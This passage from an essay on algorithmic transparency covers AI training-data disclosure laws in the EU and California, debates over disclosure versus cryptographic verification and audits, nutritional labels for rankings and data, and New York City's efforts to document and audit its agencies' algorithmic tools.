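| Fitness for a specific use | No field | How the data serves the system's intended purpose |

Both laws mainly require disclosure of where data came from. The European Commission hopes that the summaries will help copyright holders enforce their rights and help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is. But the Commission's template does not require the exact mix of sources, which someone checking for diversity would want to know.

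Large companies were slow to comply with the EU rule. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. They used 242 criteria to grade four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. The Swiss project Apertus did best, with 93 percent for transparency. Microsoft's document, which the company had not labelled as a summary under the Act, got 33 percent. The image company Bria got an A for usefulness, although it reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, so a developer can score well without telling readers much.

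OpenAI has since published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated 29 July, four days before enforcement was due to start, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which followed in September. The GPT-6 Astra summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and names one public data set, the web archive Common Crawl. The template calls for the top 10 percent of scraped domain names, ranked by how much content the company took from them, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals". It may be relying on the Commission's notice, which uses the phrase "summarised narrative form", but the template's own example is a domain name. OpenAI also writes that it filtered the data for quality, but it does not give the criteria and identifies no biases.

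OpenAI's California disclosure, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is shorter still, covering all the company's systems in five brief paragraphs. Its statement of purpose, the item closest to fitness for use, is that data helps the systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of almost any data. The two disclosures also don't obviously agree on dates. The California page says OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, while the GPT-6 Astra summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to material that others had gathered, but neither document explains it.

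Other companies may follow OpenAI's example. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many developers to model their own disclosures on these.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is trying to have the California law struck down. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remains in force (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force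 AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

A group of AI researchers told a US appeals court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Their claim resembles the one in "Follow the Data!" and needs the same qualification. The case also raises trade secrets as a reason for withholding data, which matters whenever an agency buys its software from a company. The essay discusses privacy as a reason, but not this one.

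Fitness for use is especially hard to show for a general-purpose model because it has no single use. A housing agency that wanted GPT-6 Astra to sort applications for shelter would learn from OpenAI's summary that the training data had "strong English coverage". The agency would have to test whether the model handles applications in Spanish as well as those in English, which it could do without seeing the training data.

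## Who should have to explain an algorithm, and in what form

A housing agency that tests a vendor's model pays to learn things the vendor may already know. In "Revealing Algorithmic Rankers", Stoyanovich and Goodman argue that the vendor should bear that cost by explaining its system. They were responding to researchers who preferred outside verification through audits, reverse engineering or cryptographic proof.

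### The case for checking without disclosure

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) make a detailed case for verification, which Kroll and colleagues had outlined in March 2016, before the essay appeared. They argue, in almost the same words as "Follow the Data!", that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it, and a search engine's rules may change before anyone finishes studying them. Secrecy can also be justified. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them.

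Kroll and colleagues also raise a doubt that the essays do not discuss, about whether officials followed the published rule. A woman chosen for a tax audit can read the rule and still wonder whether an official picked her on a whim. If the choice involves chance, an official could rerun the draw until it produced the name they wanted, without changing the code.

One proposal is for agencies to build systems that can prove "procedural regularity", meaning that the agency applied the same announced rule to everyone. The agency first turns its secret rule into a cryptographic commitment, a short string of data that it publishes. The string doesn't reveal the rule, but it prevents the agency from later passing off a different rule as the original. The agency makes similar commitments to a person's data and to the decision it reached. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that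 the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision, without revealing the information behind the proof. If the person sues, a court can order the agency to reveal the rule and the data, and check them against the commitments.

Audits need less cooperation from the operator. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) models them on studies in which researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. The paper opens with an early dispute over a ranker, American Airlines' booking system SABRE, which listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones. Employees called this practice "screen science". In 1984 a US regulator required the operators of booking systems to tell anyone who asked how the systems ranked flights and how much weight each criterion had.

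Sandvig and colleagues doubt that such a rule would be enough for modern platforms. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. Investigators had to feed data into the code to find out. Sandvig and colleagues suggest that discrimination may come from the combination of an algorithm and its data. Stoyanovich and Goodman made a similar argument about rankings two years later.

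Sandvig and colleagues consider five kinds of audit: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries, creating fake accounts, and recruiting people to use the platform and report what they see. They prefer the last, partly because automated queries and fake accounts risked breaking US computer crime law. Kroll and colleagues are more skeptical of audits that examine only inputs and outputs, because an auditor may see a result change without learning why.

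### Who pays for the answer

Stoyanovich and Goodman accept these verification methods as valid but "do not want to give up on disclosure". They write that a proof is useful only to people who know what they are looking for, and that reverse engineering with test cases can lead to confirmation bias. Their main objection is that verification leaves the work to individuals, for whom it may be expensive and fruitless. They would give the work to the algorithm's vendor, which they consider the "least cost avoider", a term from the economics of accident law for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply.

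The objection about cost applies well to audits. Sandvig and colleagues expect auditors to need many tests, software built for each platform, and a way to deal with hostile companies. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) also finds significant limits in external audits and proposes that platforms support auditing. But the objection does not apply to Kroll and colleagues' proposal, which makes the operator design the system, publish the commitments and produce the proofs.

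The point about knowing what to look for is stronger. In the policing example, even if the department proved that its program had applied the announced rule to its crime records, the public still would not know how many offences those records had missed. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit, writing that applying a rule consistently does not make it good policy.

A weakness of the least-cost argument is that the party that can explain a system most cheaply may also gain most from a flattering explanation. Accident law deals with this problem by making careless parties pay for the harm they cause, but a vendor that publishes a misleading explanation may pay nothing unless a law penalises it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues for placing transparency duties directly on companies that supply AI to government, but those duties would also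 need enforcement.

Stoyanovich and Goodman make a comparison with food, asking what would happen if manufacturers refused to list ingredients and left shoppers to test the food themselves. This is a good argument for labels, but it also leaves out independent checks. A food label is credible partly because somebody else can send the product to a laboratory, and an algorithm's label needs a similar check. The label in turn gives the checker specific claims to test.

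Disclosure and verification therefore work better together, and neither side disputes this. Kroll and colleagues say their methods can be used alongside transparency, and Stoyanovich and Goodman want tools that support external audits. Solon Barocas, one of Kroll's co-authors, later joined Stoyanovich in pressing New York City for disclosure.

### From a drawing to Ranking Facts

The 2016 essay includes a drawing of a label called Ranking Facts, meant for someone choosing a computer science program. It compares the top ten departments with the full list, lists the attributes that most affect the ranking, and plots the scores so that readers can see where they are nearly the same. Stoyanovich and Goodman suggest a different tool for the departments themselves, which would let each one change its own figures and see how its rank changes.

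By 2018 the label was a working web application. In *A Nutritional Label for Rankings*, Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it on three data sets: the computer science departments, ProPublica's COMPAS data on 6,889 people, and credit records for 1,000 people in Germany. Users could also upload their own data. The label has five main parts.

The Recipe gives the formula, with each attribute's weight. The Ingredients list the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not they are in the formula. In the department example, the GRE appears in the Recipe but has little connection with the outcome. A more detailed view shows that its median is about the same in the top ten as in the whole list. This shows clearly that a weight can mislead. But the application also lets the designer choose between raw and normalized values, the choice that decided whether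 MIT or Yale ranked higher in the imaginary formula. Yang and colleagues do not say that the Recipe reports which one was used.

The Stability part fits a straight line to the scores, once for the top ten and once for the full list. In the department example, a slope of 0.25 or less counts as unstable because neighbouring scores are close together. This threshold would not work as a general standard, because multiplying every score by 100 makes the slope 100 times steeper without changing the ranking. If scores run from 0 to 1, the steepest possible slope for ten items is about 0.15 with the usual method of fitting a line, so every top ten would count as unstable.

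A single slope can also hide ties. If one department scored 20 and the next nine all scored 10, the slope would be about 0.55 and the top ten would be labeled stable, even though the order of the nine tied departments was arbitrary. The slope also doesn't measure what happens when the weights change.

The label's Fairness part compares two groups, such as large and small departments, using three statistical tests. Each test calculates how likely the result would be if group membership made no difference. For example, if large and small departments were equally common and a coin toss decided each place, a top ten with no small departments would occur on average once in 1,024 tries. The label marks the ranking as "fair" or "unfair" based on these tests. The Diversity part uses pie charts to compare the makeup of the top ten with that of the full list. In the example, all of the top ten are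 large departments.

The fairness tests work only with attributes that have two values, so a user with the COMPAS data would have to reduce race to something like Black and not Black. A bigger problem is that the tests give a one-word verdict, but whether an imbalance is unfair depends on what the ranking is for. The tests detect that large departments dominate the list, but they may dominate it because they publish more papers, which is what the ranking measures.

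Yang and colleagues describe how the label works but do not report testing whether it helps readers. In their demonstration, a presenter guides the user through the label, whereas a student choosing a program would read it alone. A useful experiment would give some people the label and others only the formula and data, then compare what they understood and which departments they chose.

### Labels that travel with data

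In May 2018, Stoyanovich and Howe, in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, extended the idea from rankings to data sets and models. They set out seven properties that distinguish a label from ordinary documentation:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Comprehensible | Short, simple and clear, without a full processing history |
| Consultative | Information that people can act on |
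| Comparable | A standard that lets people compare related products |
| Concrete | More than general statements about where the data came from |
| Computable | A format that software can read, for example to warn of misuse |
| Composable | Labels that can be combined when data sets are combined |
| Concomitant | A label that stays with the data and changes as people process it |

The first four properties are mainly for human readers. OpenAI's California disclosure would not qualify as concrete. The consultative property matters most to the people a system affects. Stoyanovich and Howe were working on a system to recommend services to homeless families, and they point out that a family may be the only one who knows whether its recorded income or health problems are accurate. If a label named the information behind a recommendation, the family could correct that information.

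Composability is the hardest to achieve. Suppose a clinic and a shelter each have records on 1,000 people, 300 of them under 25, so both labels correctly say that 30 percent are young. An analyst joins the tables and keeps the 400 people who appear in both. If only 20 of them are young, the share has fallen to 5 percent. The analyst can't work this out from the two labels, which are consistent with any share from 0 to 75 percent, and has to calculate a new label from the joined records.

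The seven properties also conflict with one another. A short label may leave out detail needed for a technical decision, and a standard format may have no place for an unusual problem, such as interviews held within earshot of a shelter queue. Stoyanovich and Howe leave open when software can generate labels automatically. Software could count the young people in the joined table, but a person would have to add that the interviews could be overheard.

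### False hope and hidden politics

A more basic objection came from danah boyd (2016), founder of the research institute Data & Society, in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*. In November 2016 she told a European Parliament roundtable that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and obscures the politics at stake. Her example was Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The code was public, skilled programmers worked with it regularly, and everyone agreed on what it should do, but it still took two and a half years for anyone to find the flaw.

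Much of boyd's argument agrees with Stoyanovich's essays. boyd says that people would learn nothing from Facebook's News Feed algorithm without the data, because it personalises each user's feed by comparing that user with others. She adds that demanding the data would violate users' privacy. "Follow the Data!" suggests statistical summaries and synthetic records as a partial solution to the privacy problem, although these work poorly for small groups.

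The essays have less of an answer to boyd's main point, that people have not agreed on what algorithms should achieve. She describes software that shops use to schedule their workers' hours as efficiently as possible. The workers get erratic schedules, and their children suffer. She blames how shops deploy the software, the goal they set for it, and who has the power to change it. Workers could learn from a label that the software maximises efficiency, but that would not give them a say in their hours.

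Stoyanovich and Goodman partly address this when they complain that rankings hide their makers' values, since disclosure can reveal a goal that people then dispute. boyd wants society to settle its values first and hold builders to them, but people often learn what they object to by seeing how a system treats them. Her warning applies more directly to the "fair" and "unfair" verdicts in Ranking Facts, which turn a disputed value into a test result.

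### New York's abandoned cards

Stoyanovich had a chance to apply these ideas on New York City's task force, which Mayor de Blasio appointed in May 2018. Its members developed "ADS Cards", named after the law's term "automated decision system", to collect specific details about each system from its developers and operators. The cards drew on research that included the Ranking Facts paper, according to *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019). At the start of 2019 the city made the task force abandon the cards, for reasons that were still unclear in April to Stoyanovich and Barocas, who were both members.

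In any case, the members had no systems to fill in cards for. When Stoyanovich and Barocas testified on 4 April 2019, nearly eleven months after their appointment, the city had not identified any to them. Only the day before, it had suggested that two examples might follow. City officials cited privacy and security concerns. Stoyanovich and Barocas replied that the members could not weigh those concerns without basic details about real systems, and they asked the Council to give the task force legal authority to demand those details.

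*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a history of the task force by its critics, describes a stronger 2017 draft of the law that would have required the mayor to publish a list of all automated decision systems and their purposes. The Council dropped this requirement in negotiations, so the task force had to depend on the city's goodwill.

The city did have a real difficulty, because the law's definition was broad enough to cover a simple spreadsheet and the members spent months failing to agree on a better one. But they did not need a perfect definition to examine an obvious case. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published a chart of known systems in New York, compiled from press reports and other public documents.

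The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) says the members eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. It recommends a central body to guide agencies, and public reports on the most important systems where the law and security allow. These reports "may include" the types of data used and the results of any assessments. Some members wanted a much more detailed list of what agencies should report, but the group could not agree on one. A city spokesperson told MuckRock (*With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*) that the report reflected "an overwhelming consensus". The members reached that consensus partly by choosing more general recommendations.

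New York has since gone further with Local Law 35, which requires agencies to report each year on their algorithmic tools, including, according to the City of New York's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*, the data sets used and the role of any vendor. The latest edition, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools in use at 19 agencies in 2025, up from 55 tools the year before. The office asked agencies for more detail about their data after holding feedback sessions in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people, which is some evidence that readers found the earlier descriptions not detailed enough.

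One entry covers a ranker that helps the city's child welfare agency decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. A model estimates how likely each family is to apply to and qualify for a homeless shelter within a year. The entry describes the training, input and output data separately. The agency trained the model on 140,242 observations from 2014 to 2020, tested it on another 34,508, and began using it in April 2023.

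This is enough to raise good questions about whether the model is fit for use. The training data ends in 2020, and the entry lists no update in 2025. The model also predicts shelter applications, so a family that lost its home and moved in with relatives might not count as a case of need. But the entry leaves out error rates, known biases, attribute weights and how close the scores are near the cutoff. A family that missed out could not learn why from the entry, although the model is only one of several ways the agency finds families to help.

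Nobody outside the agencies routinely checks these entries. Agencies certify their own reports, and the technology office has no way to verify all of them independently, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

In November 2025 the Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) describes as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate AI in the city. The bills provide for an independent office to audit agencies' AI tools and investigate public complaints, according to the New York City Council (2025). They also call for citywide standards on fairness testing and independent evaluation, and for a public list of the AI systems the office has assessed before deployment. If the office gets enough staff and access, it could check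 what agencies report about their own tools, and residents would not have to run the tests themselves.
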